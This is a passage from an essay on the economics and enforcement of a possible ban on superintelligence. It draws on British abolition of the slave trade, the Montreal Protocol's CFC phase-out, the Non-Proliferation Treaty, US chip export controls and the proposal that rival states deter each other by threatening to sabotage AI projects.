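Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that overproduction had made slavery unprofitable. The New York Review of Books quotes his conclusion that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition". In his account, the sugar islands had grown rich behind laws that protected them from foreign competition, then produced more than they could sell at a good price. Output in the British West Indies more than doubled between 1750 and 1775. The American Revolution cut off the planters' food supplies, and about 15,000 slaves starved in Jamaica between 1780 and 1787. British manufacturers, who wanted free trade, came to resent the planters' privileges.

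Williams did not always claim this much. In *From Williams's Thesis to Williams Thesis*, Brandon (2017) distinguishes a strong version of his argument, in which industrial capitalism could not coexist with slavery, from a weaker one, in which economic change only gave abolitionists an opportunity. Williams's 1938 doctoral thesis is closer to the weaker version. It describes abolitionists attacking the slave trade as bad policy because they needed to win over people who thought mainly about money.

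In 1977 the historian Seymour Drescher replied with *Econocide*, whose title means economic suicide. He used trade statistics to show that the West Indies were becoming more important to Britain. Their share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, just as Parliament was abolishing the slave trade. Britain had also recently captured fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana that planters wanted to fill with slaves. According to Stamatov's *Beyond and against capitalism* (2014), investors in the slave trade normally earned slightly under 10 per cent, while government bonds paid 3 to 3.5 per cent. The historian David Eltis found that slave labour was worth most to the Atlantic economy between 1816 and 1865, after Britain and the United States had outlawed the overseas slave trade.

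Most historians now side with Drescher, but a few still defend Williams. Drescher's *Antislavery Debates* (2011) names Selwyn Carrington and David Beck Ryden among them. In *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001), Ryden points out that both sides had relied on London sugar prices, which were raised by wartime shipping costs and inflation. He used Jamaican prices instead, adjusted for inflation, and found that they fell over the eighteenth century, rose briefly during the Haitian Revolution and then dropped sharply. His later book, *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, argues that the weak sugar economy after 1799 gave the abolitionists a decisive advantage.

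This is good evidence that many planters were in trouble when Parliament voted. Burnard (2020), in *Slavery and Industrialization*, accepts that a slump around 1805–07 affected the politics of abolition, although he considers the decline thesis the weakest part of Williams's work. But the glut doesn't show that the industry had no future. Over the next thirty-five years, sugar production in competing slave economies more than tripled. British planters and merchants kept making fortunes from the Caribbean until 1846, according to a passage quoted in History Reclaimed's *Empires Featured Slavery*. A slump lasting a few years can at most explain why the planters had trouble finding allies in 1807, not why Britain spent the next sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trade.

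The equivalent for AI would be a crash in the industry. Companies would have less money to spend on lobbying, and investors would have less to lose from a ban. But the technology would remain useful, so other countries would still have a reason to develop it, just as Cuba and Brazil still had a reason to grow sugar with slave labor.

### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimated Britain's average yearly losses from 1808 to 1867 as follows.

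| Source of loss | Per cent of national income |
| --- | --- |
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
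| **Total given by Kaufmann and Pape** | **1.78** |
| **Actual sum of the items** | **1.95** |

The two totals differ by 0.17, which is the figure for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left those exports out of their total because the slave trade figure already includes goods supplied to slave traders, but this is a guess. Whichever total is used, lost trade made up about three-quarters of the cost, and the suppression effort less than 3 per cent.

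Any such estimate depends on what people would otherwise have done. A Liverpool merchant who could no longer ship slaves could put the same money into cotton, so counting all the lost business as a loss to the country would overstate the cost. But even half of Kaufmann and Pape's figure would be large compared with the average of 0.23 per cent of national output that rich countries spent from 1975 to 1996 on foreign aid that was not tied to buying the donor's goods.

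Compensation looks small in the table because the £20 million is spread over sixty years. Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt imply that the full sum was nearly 6 per cent of one year's national output. Parliament was trying to cut spending at the time, and officials projected a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years to pay the compensation.

Free labour was not the cheap substitute for slavery that abolitionists had hoped for, because many freed people refused to work under plantation discipline. Planters brought in hundreds of thousands of contract labourers from India but never recovered their old advantage. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since Cuba had plenty of fertile land and European farmers were starting to grow sugar beet.

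Britain had no equally cheap substitute for slave-grown sugar, and its consumers paid the difference. Duties that favoured sugar from Britain's own colonies cost them between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, so every four years they paid about as much as the slave owners had received in compensation. After Parliament voted in 1846 to equalise the duties, cheap slave-grown sugar came in from Cuba and Brazil, whose planters bought more slaves to meet the demand. By the late 1840s, traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, only slightly fewer than at the peak in the 1780s, even though Britain was paying a navy to stop the trade.

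### How a chemical company came to support a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued against restrictions in the meantime. In a 1986 statement, DuPont said it had thought there was time to do the research first.

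*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's change of mind to its profits as well as the science. In the 1970s American consumers, and then regulators, turned against aerosol sprays containing CFCs. That left American producers with too many factories and thin profits. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements by the end of the decade, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

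In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs and to face less competition. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs. But the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. Smith (1998) describes how DuPont went from leading the industry's opposition to lobbying for a stronger treaty.

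The theory that bans follow decline only partly fits CFCs. They had become a poor business for DuPont, but people were using more of them, and the industry expected demand to keep growing by several per cent a year. Governments needed the leading producer to have something better to sell, but they did not have to wait for CFCs to become useless.

The small number of CFC producers also helped. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes an account in which eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs made up only 3 per cent of its sales.

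### Which came first, the ban or the substitutes

Research on substitutes for CFCs increased after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, although people often say the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared molecules that could replace CFCs with similar molecules unrelated to ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles about them rose by 500 per cent. The published version, Dugoua (2025), concludes that agreements can create the innovation that makes complying with them affordable.

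Dugoua's comparison rules out a general boom in chemistry, but it cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of new American regulations, which came shortly before it. But reports from the time support Dugoua's main point. In March 1988 DuPont and another producer expected safety tests on their leading substitutes to take at least five years, and DuPont had just found that a promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). When DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, it warned that architects might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes if alternatives were late (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

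Chemists therefore had good candidate substitutes before the treaty, which then led companies to turn them into products. The governments that signed in 1987 took a moderate risk, and they started cautiously by agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Falkner (2005) calls that first agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and credits later changes with transforming it. By 1992, members had agreed to end nearly all CFC production in industrial countries by 1996.

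Two other parts of the treaty dealt with countries that might stay out. Members could not import CFCs from non-members, so a country that refused to join lost customers. Britain had done the opposite in 1846, when it opened its market to slave-grown sugar. In 1990 members also created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did.

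### What a ban on AI would give up

AI is not losing its value. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $650 billion or so in capital spending for the year, mostly on AI data centres. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion on the same measure in February 2026. By then, about 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

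US national income is roughly $27 trillion a year, so a sacrifice of 1.8 per cent, like Britain's, would be a little under $500 billion. The four companies' planned spending is about a third more than that.

But the two amounts aren't directly comparable, because Kaufmann and Pape estimated income that Britain lost, whereas capital spending is money that companies invest in the hope of future income. If a ban stopped some of that spending, the engineers, electricity and steel could go to other uses, and the country would lose only the extra income that AI would have earned over those uses. A ban on superintelligence alone would also still let companies run existing models for paying customers, and they need many of the new data centres to do that.

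The larger cost is the growth that AI might have brought, and economists disagree widely about how much that is. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. A year later the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in American productivity over a decade at less than 1 per cent. Both were writing about much weaker systems than today's and did not try to value superintelligence.

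If a ban reduced growth from 2.5 to 2 per cent a year, national income after four years would be about 2 per cent lower than without the ban, which is already more than Britain's average loss. After twenty years it would be about 9 per cent lower. If superintelligence would have made growth several times faster, as some of its developers expect, the ban would cost far more than Britain paid. People who expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe would subtract that harm from its benefits and might conclude that the ban costs nothing.

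The cost also depends on what the ban covers. A ban limited to superintelligence would mostly take away expected profits, whereas a broader one would also restrict products companies already sell.

### Substitutes for superintelligence

Campaigners usually offer two substitutes. The first is "tool" AI, meaning systems that do particular jobs under human direction. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its developers at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes allowing AI to be highly intelligent, general or autonomous, but not all three at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is working on a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

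The other substitute is to keep using the models that already exist. This could be worth a great deal, because businesses take a long time to adapt to new technology. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw most of the productivity gains in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings around electric motors. If AI follows a similar course, companies could keep finding better uses for today's models for years after a ban.

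Tool AI is a less stable substitute than the coolants that replaced CFCs, because customers keep asking for tools that do more by themselves. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act will beat systems that only advise, because a person who must approve every step slows the work down. Programming has since moved in this direction, as companies that used to sell software for suggesting the next line of code now sell agents that carry out whole tasks. In the comments on *What does it take to ban a thing?*, one reader hopes that narrow AI will be so useful that people lose interest in taking greater risks. Another replies that there is no clear line between narrow AI and the riskier kind, and the evidence so far favors this second view.

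How well the substitutes would work also depends on who wants superintelligence and why. A hospital that wants earlier cancer diagnoses may be satisfied with a good diagnostic tool. A drug company would probably accept a set of specialised models, though it might miss discoveries that a more general system would have made. An investor who bought shares in a company that could one day do most of the world's work would not accept a diagnostic tool as a substitute.

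Governments want better health care and faster growth, which existing models and tools could partly provide. Some also want an advantage over their rivals, including a military one. No substitute product can provide that advantage, although a government might give it up if it were confident that its rivals had done the same.

### Whether any AI company could become the next DuPont

Like the CFC industry, AI has only a few leading producers, and some of them might support a ban that protected their position. Established West Indian planters are an older precedent. In 1763 they lobbied against Britain taking more sugar islands, because new land meant more competition. After Britain ended its own slave trade, they supported aggressive action against foreign slave traders, who were supplying their competitors.

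A company with the best model might similarly welcome a rule that stopped everyone at the present level. But its advantage would probably shrink, since competitors could keep improving until they reached the limit. Customers would then have several equally good models, and prices would fall. DuPont supported restrictions because it expected to move from a cheap commodity to a specialised product with high profits, whereas a limit on AI might turn the leading company's product into a commodity.

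The companies also differ in how much they could lose. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earned large profits before the current AI boom and would survive a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business. Their existing models could still earn money, but investors have valued the two companies for what they might build next. If a company like DuPont emerges, it is more likely to be one of the larger firms, or a new one that sells safe systems and wants the law to exclude more dangerous competitors.

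Dugoua's findings suggest that a ban could help create such a company by giving researchers a reason to work on AI that people can control. A ban could also encourage them to find ways round the rules, such as training more powerful models within a fixed limit on computing power. Regulators could tell a harmless coolant from a CFC by its chemical formula, but there is no comparable test for AI.

Trade restrictions would be weaker as well. Treaty members could refuse to buy AI services from non-members and stop selling them advanced chips. That would hurt a company that planned to export superintelligence more than it would hurt a government that wanted to use it at home for research or weapons.

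### Who would lose, and who might pay them

The owners of AI companies would lose most visibly from a ban, followed by chipmakers, lenders and the builders of data centres. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would lose exports. Ordinary savers would lose too, because seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main American share index, at the start of 2026. Most of these savers never chose to invest in superintelligence, and many probably don't know that some of their money is in it.

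Compensation on the British scale would be possible but very expensive. The same share of annual national output would be about $1.8 trillion for the United States today. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic together at about $1.2 trillion in early 2026, so that sum would have been enough to buy both companies, but not the chipmakers and the other large technology companies as well.

American law might not require the government to compensate companies for an AI ban. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas did not have to compensate a brewer whose property lost much of its value when the state banned alcohol. A court might treat an AI ban the same way, particularly if companies kept their data centres and could still run permitted models. Whether to compensate them would then be mainly a political decision.

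Most abolitionists objected to compensating slave owners because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person. Campaigners against superintelligence could object that taxpayers should not reward companies for creating a danger. A promise of full compensation would also encourage investors to put more money into superintelligence research before a ban took effect. Governments could reduce this problem by paying only for equipment that companies had bought before a certain date, or by buying their computing power for medical and scientific work.

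Poorer countries have few AI companies to compensate, but a ban could deprive them of cheaper medical advice, teaching and technical help that more advanced systems might have provided. A fund like the ozone treaty's could pay for access to permitted models and for the electricity and internet connections needed to use them. It would also give AI companies many new customers for the products they could still sell.

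## Enforcement by a dominant power

Britain tried paying other governments to give up the slave trade before it tried forcing them. Under a treaty of 1817, it gave Spain £400,000, and Spain promised to end the trade throughout its empire by 1820. But slavers kept landing captives in Spanish Cuba until 1867.

A dominant enforcer is a state strong enough to make others comply with a ban and willing to bear most of the cost. Britain after 1815 is the best example. It had by far the world's largest navy, and Kaufmann and Pape credit its direct efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade. Domestic politics explains why British voters accepted the expense. Whether another state could do the same for advanced AI depends more on how Britain enforced the ban and which countries gave in than on those politics.

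### Treaties, searches and courts

Most governments agreed with Britain in principle quite early. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all banned the slave trade or promised to. But none of them made a serious naval effort to enforce its commitment, and Britain had no right to do it for them.

During the Napoleonic Wars, British warships stopped enemy slave ships under the laws of war. Britain wanted to continue this in peacetime, but in 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled that the navy had acted illegally in seizing the French slave ship Le Louis. Scott said no government could "force the way to the liberation of Africa" at the expense of other countries' sovereignty. As *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) explains, Britain now needed a separate treaty with each country whose ships it wanted to stop.

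These treaties created a mutual right of search, which let each navy stop suspected slavers flying the other's flag. The captors took the ship to a mixed commission court, where a judge from each country heard the case. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots for an arbitrator from one side or the other, so whether a slaver went free could depend on the arbitrator's nationality. The courts could condemn a ship and free the captives, but they could not punish the crew. Martinez counts more than 600 cases and nearly 80,000 people freed. Later treaties, such as Spain's of 1835, added equipment clauses that let the courts condemn slave ships with no captives on board.

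### Changing flags

Slavers could evade enforcement by sailing under the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. For years Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator, which exempted the trade from Angola to Brazil. The United States had banned slave imports from 1808 but refused to let British officers board American ships, and its own patrols were weak, so slavers often used its flag. Traders also bought faster ships, sent out old ones as decoys, formed associations to share their losses and insured themselves against capture.

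The navy responded by sending more ships. The West Africa Squadron, which hunted slavers almost exclusively from 1819 to 1869, had fewer than ten ships on station before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Roughly 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, most of them from disease. The death rate is disputed. The head of the Admiralty told Parliament that yearly deaths had fallen from 5 per cent of the squadron in 1845 to 2 per cent in 1847, while the historian Philip Curtin put the average closer to 20 per cent.

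Slavers still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, about a third fewer than arrived in the 1790s. But British ships had carried about half of those in the 1790s, so traders from other countries must have expanded their business considerably after Britain withdrew.

The naval historian Christopher Lloyd estimated that the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who succeeded Wilberforce as the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, quoted a saying among customs officers that nobody could suppress smuggling with profits above 30 per cent. A trader making that much could lose one ship in ten and treat the loss as an ordinary cost.

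### Weak targets and strong ones

Britain put pressure on all the main slave-trading countries, with very different results.

| Country | British pressure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portugal | Seized Portuguese slavers without Portugal's consent from 1839 | Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842 |
| Brazil | Authorised seizures in 1845 and raided Brazilian harbours in 1850 | Brazil closed the trade within about three years |
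| Spain | Paid for a treaty, then patrolled off Cuba, but withdrew in 1858 | Cuba banned slave imports in 1867 |
| France | Searched French ships under an 1831 agreement, but had to suspend it in 1845 | France freed its slaves in 1848, after a revolution |
| United States | Claimed a right in 1841 to check whether ships were really American, then backed down | The United States accepted mutual search in 1862, during its civil war |

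Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, turned to force against Portugal because treaties had achieved little. An 1839 Act of Parliament let the navy bring Portuguese slave ships before British courts and protected its officers from lawsuits. The Duke of Wellington objected that seizing foreign ships in peacetime risked "universal war", but Portugal was too weak to go to war over the seizures.

The same methods were dangerous when they provoked France or the United States, which were both strong states. From 1841, British searches of French ships angered France so much that the two governments could not repair their alliance. Kaufmann and Pape think this pushed Britain towards Russia, its main rival, and so contributed to the Crimean War. In 1858, British warships began stopping suspected slave ships in Cuban waters. The United States reacted so fiercely that Britain called the warships off,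 fearing that the Americans would seize Cuba. This protected Spain's slave traders, even though Spain itself was weak.

French and American policy changed because of events at home. Republicans freed France's slaves after taking power in 1848. By 1862, the slave states had left the US Congress, and Abraham Lincoln's government wanted British goodwill during the Civil War. British pressure therefore worked only on countries that could not hurt Britain much in return. That was enough to end most of the slave trade because, by the 1840s, Brazil and Cuba were buying most of the captives.

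### Why Brazil gave way

The historian Niall Ferguson wrote that when the British wanted Brazil to abolish the slave trade, "they simply sent a gunboat". *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that this leaves out Brazil's own part in the decision. Brazil had made the trade a crime in 1831, under British pressure, but the law had no effect. Brazil faced provincial revolts throughout the 1830s, and its government could hardly have policed the coast even if it had wanted to.

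By 1850 Brazil's Conservative government had put down the last of the revolts and had a navy and a working police force. That June, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On 11 July the Council of State, which advised the emperor, concluded that a long conflict with Britain would ruin trade, might encourage slaves to revolt and would leave Brazil exposed if it went to war with Argentina. The foreign minister told deputies that every other civilised country now opposed the slave trade and asked whether Brazil could "resist the torrent". Slave imports fell from about 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

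Historians disagree about how much credit the British navy deserves for ending the Brazilian slave trade. The Brazilian justice minister had already ordered police action against slave traders before the British stepped up their attacks. Leslie Bethell, who wrote the standard history, concludes that British action at least greatly sped up a change that Brazil might have made anyway. This seems right, and it limits what any enforcer can expect to achieve without local cooperation. The British could burn ships in a harbour, but they needed Brazilian officials to arrest traders on shore year after year.

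### A ban in expectation of pressure

In March 1792, before anyone had threatened it, the Danish government decreed that its subjects must stop carrying slaves to the Danish West Indies from the start of 1803. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, calls this a "preemptive strike". Danish ministers were convinced that Britain and France would soon abolish their own slave trades and then press smaller countries to follow, and they wanted to avoid a clash at sea.

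The ban was easier to adopt because the slave trade mattered little to the Danish economy and the forts in West Africa were expensive to maintain. The finance minister behind the decree, Ernst Schimmelmann, was also the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies, and the ten-year delay gave planters time to buy more people. Denmark acted because its ministers expected larger countries to act too, though Britain took another fifteen years to abolish its trade and France restored slavery in 1802. Similarly, if the United States and China seemed likely to ban superintelligence, governments with no leading AI company might well ban it first, since they would lose little and could hope for better terms.

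### Anti-slavery and empire

French and American critics at the time called the campaign a pretext. Later critics argued that it helped Europeans conquer Africa. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021), a chapter in a history of humanitarian intervention, describes how the treaties against the slave trade established the idea that states could use military force to enforce a humanitarian norm. The next part of the book covers intervention as a colonial practice.

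Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, shows how suppressing the slave trade could lead to colonial rule. In 1851 Britain intervened there to install a ruler who would cooperate against the trade. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed the town in 1861. In 1890 a conference of European powers in Brussels recommended colonial administration, fortified posts and railways as ways of fighting the slave trade inside Africa.

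Kaufmann and Pape reply that Britain could not have been seeking an empire. Its West African bases were thousands of miles from the sea routes that mattered, and Lagos was the first with much commercial promise. The bases became useful for expansion in the 1880s, which nobody could have foreseen in 1807. This convincingly answers the charge that abolition was a pretext from the start, but it doesn't answer the later criticism, because people in Lagos lost their independence whatever British ministers had intended in 1807. A later government may be able to use the powers an enforcer acquired for one purpose to pursue another.

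### Rivals who kept their own weapons

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, even though the two countries had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. Pressure from both, and from Western European governments, led South Africa to abandon the test.

The United States and the Soviet Union had worked together in this way since the 1960s, when they jointly drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids other members to build nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear members accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. In return for these members' restraint, the nuclear powers promised only to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, which Gibbons (2021) describes as a "watered down" response to calls for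 a real commitment.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the regime to a cartel. They argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce reluctant states, and could manage this only because most states complied willingly. The regime seems to have worked fairly well, since most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons never got them.

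Enforcement was uneven, however, because each superpower was tempted to make exceptions for its friends. The United States forced Taiwan to end a nuclear weapons programme in 1988 but did much less about Pakistan's, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Cooperation between the great powers has also declined. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a Quincy Institute policy brief that argues for reviving it, describes Russia and China as former partners that now protect Iran and North Korea from sanctions. It also says the United States damaged their trust by leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

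Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider non-proliferation as a model for AI. They think no other multilateral way of governing a powerful military technology has a strong precedent. Great powers like it because it protects their lead, and they can tolerate some cheating because the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

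This model is weak for AI because it leaves the leading countries free to continue. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it could be enough if AI becomes safer as it advances, so that the leaders have little reason to take risks. They consider it insufficient if taking risks remains advantageous. People who want to ban superintelligence believe the first country to build it could cause a catastrophe, so stopping other countries afterward would be too late.

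### American power over chips

American control over advanced chips is the closest equivalent in AI to the Royal Navy. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. A Taiwanese company manufactures them, but it uses American software and equipment, and the United States claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology. Britain needed another country's permission to search its ships, whereas the United States can restrict chip exports without such permission because it can threaten to cut off foreign suppliers from American technology.

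The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got round the rules in ways that resemble changing flags. They rented chips in other countries' data centres, and some may have bought them through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes questions about whether Chinese firms with operations in places such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 the US government stated that it requires a licence for sales to such subsidiaries, wherever they are.

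A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, and those already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

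Early signs suggest that these controls hurt Chinese developers without stopping them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies under pressure from both the US government and American competitors. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only a prediction, from a company with an interest in how people see the controls, but it implies that Moonshot would keep releasing major models even then.

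### How China can resist

Chinese developers can also get around the controls by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says this could undercut the chip restrictions. American companies are trying to prevent distillation, but they also want to sell their models to the public, and anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. Distillation would be less useful under a ban because there would be no better American model to learn from.

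China also makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's, which have lagged behind Nvidia's. To support domestic chips, Chinese regulators have at times discouraged companies from buying American ones, which suggests that the government is willing to accept slower progress for independence. Each new American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

China's strongest leverage so far comes from outside the AI industry. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and missiles. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies mostly owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, and each government agreed to suspend its new restrictions for a year (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year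 Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* gives the terms). The United States kept its main controls on chips, but like Britain in 1841, it had pressed a country that could retaliate, and it gave way on the point in dispute.

### What the American government wants

The US government has been using its power over chips to win the AI race. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the November rule and describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The title can mislead, because the announcement uses "super intelligence" as a general name for today's AI and does not propose to stop anyone in America from building more powerful systems.

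The administration has also loosened its own restrictions when it saw an advantage. In early 2026 it made it easier for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than those it had allowed before. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including a cap on exported computing power at half of what the seller ships to American customers. Trump had said that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Taking a share may make other countries doubt that the US is serious about its restrictions, just as they would have doubted Britain's commitment to abolition if it had licensed Spanish slavers in return for a quarter of their profits.

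The administration has not wanted international rules either. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump has since sounded a little more flexible. Reuters reported in early November 2026 that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks leave room for some safety measures at home, but the government is still far from preparing to enforce a worldwide ban.

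### If the United States acted alone

A future American government might take a different view. If it banned superintelligence at home, the ban would stop several of the companies closest to building it. The government could then refuse chips to any country that did not follow. Most American allies would probably comply, because they depend on the United States for defence and chips. Some might act in advance, as Denmark did.

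The difficulty would be that Chinese developers could catch up with American companies that had stopped, much as competitors took over much of the British slavers' business after 1807. Chip controls would slow Chinese developers down, perhaps by years, and the delay could be valuable if researchers or diplomats used it well. But the controls would only delay them, and voters would see a rival catching up while American companies stood still. Britain kept up its campaign for sixty years partly because falling behind Cuba in sugar did not threaten its safety, but few Americans would feel safe falling behind China in AI.

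Sanctions or military threats could add to the pressure on China, but the history of the slave trade gives little reason to expect them to work on a nuclear power with the world's second-largest economy. The Brazilian case suggests that they would be most likely to work if China's leaders were already inclined to stop and needed a push. Unlike Brazil's government in the 1830s, China's government is able to enforce a ban on its own companies once it has decided on one.

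### If the United States and China acted together

Together the two governments could enforce a ban on almost everyone else. They have the leading developers and could offer other countries chips, models and investment, or withhold them. The NPT shows that rivals can cooperate in this way without trusting each other or settling other disputes. It also suggests that they would need to make the bargain attractive to other countries. Countries that gave up frontier development could receive cheap access to permitted AI, just as non-nuclear states received help with nuclear energy.

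But the superpowers never had to give up their own nuclear weapons to stop others from getting them, whereas the United States and China would have to stop building more advanced AI themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues could not find a clear case in which great powers had agreed to stop developing an important weapon without a replacement for it. A joint ban would therefore require the two countries to agree to more than the NPT did. Without such an agreement, they might settle for a cartel that kept frontier AI from everyone else while they continued to race each other. This might make terrorism or accidents elsewhere less likely, but it would do little to reduce the danger that campaigners fear most.

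### Threats of sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that no great power would let a rival gain control of superintelligence, because doing so could leave it defenceless. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and cyberattacks that quietly spoiled a training run, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If each side knew the other would do this, neither would try to gain control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the great powers.

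Having the United States and China restrain each other is attractive because it requires neither a world authority nor an enforcer willing to restrain itself. It also doesn't depend on a strong state submitting to policing by a stronger one, which it will not do.

One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds. A government must therefore judge how close the rival is, and it could easily be wrong, especially if the progress came from better algorithms in an ordinary-looking data centre. Neither government has publicly said what level of AI development it would attack, and both would have the same trouble defining that level as anyone drafting a ban.

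Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009–10, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. An AI developer that lost a data centre would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models. It might rebuild in secret, and rivals would then know less about its work and have more reason to fear it.

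Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to make the threat safer, such as clear rules of escalation and data centres built far from cities. These would help, but the arrangement would still depend on two nuclear powers threatening to attack each other's most valuable industry on uncertain evidence. It is more plausible as a reason for them to negotiate than as a permanent way to enforce a ban.

### Whether an enforcer would bind itself

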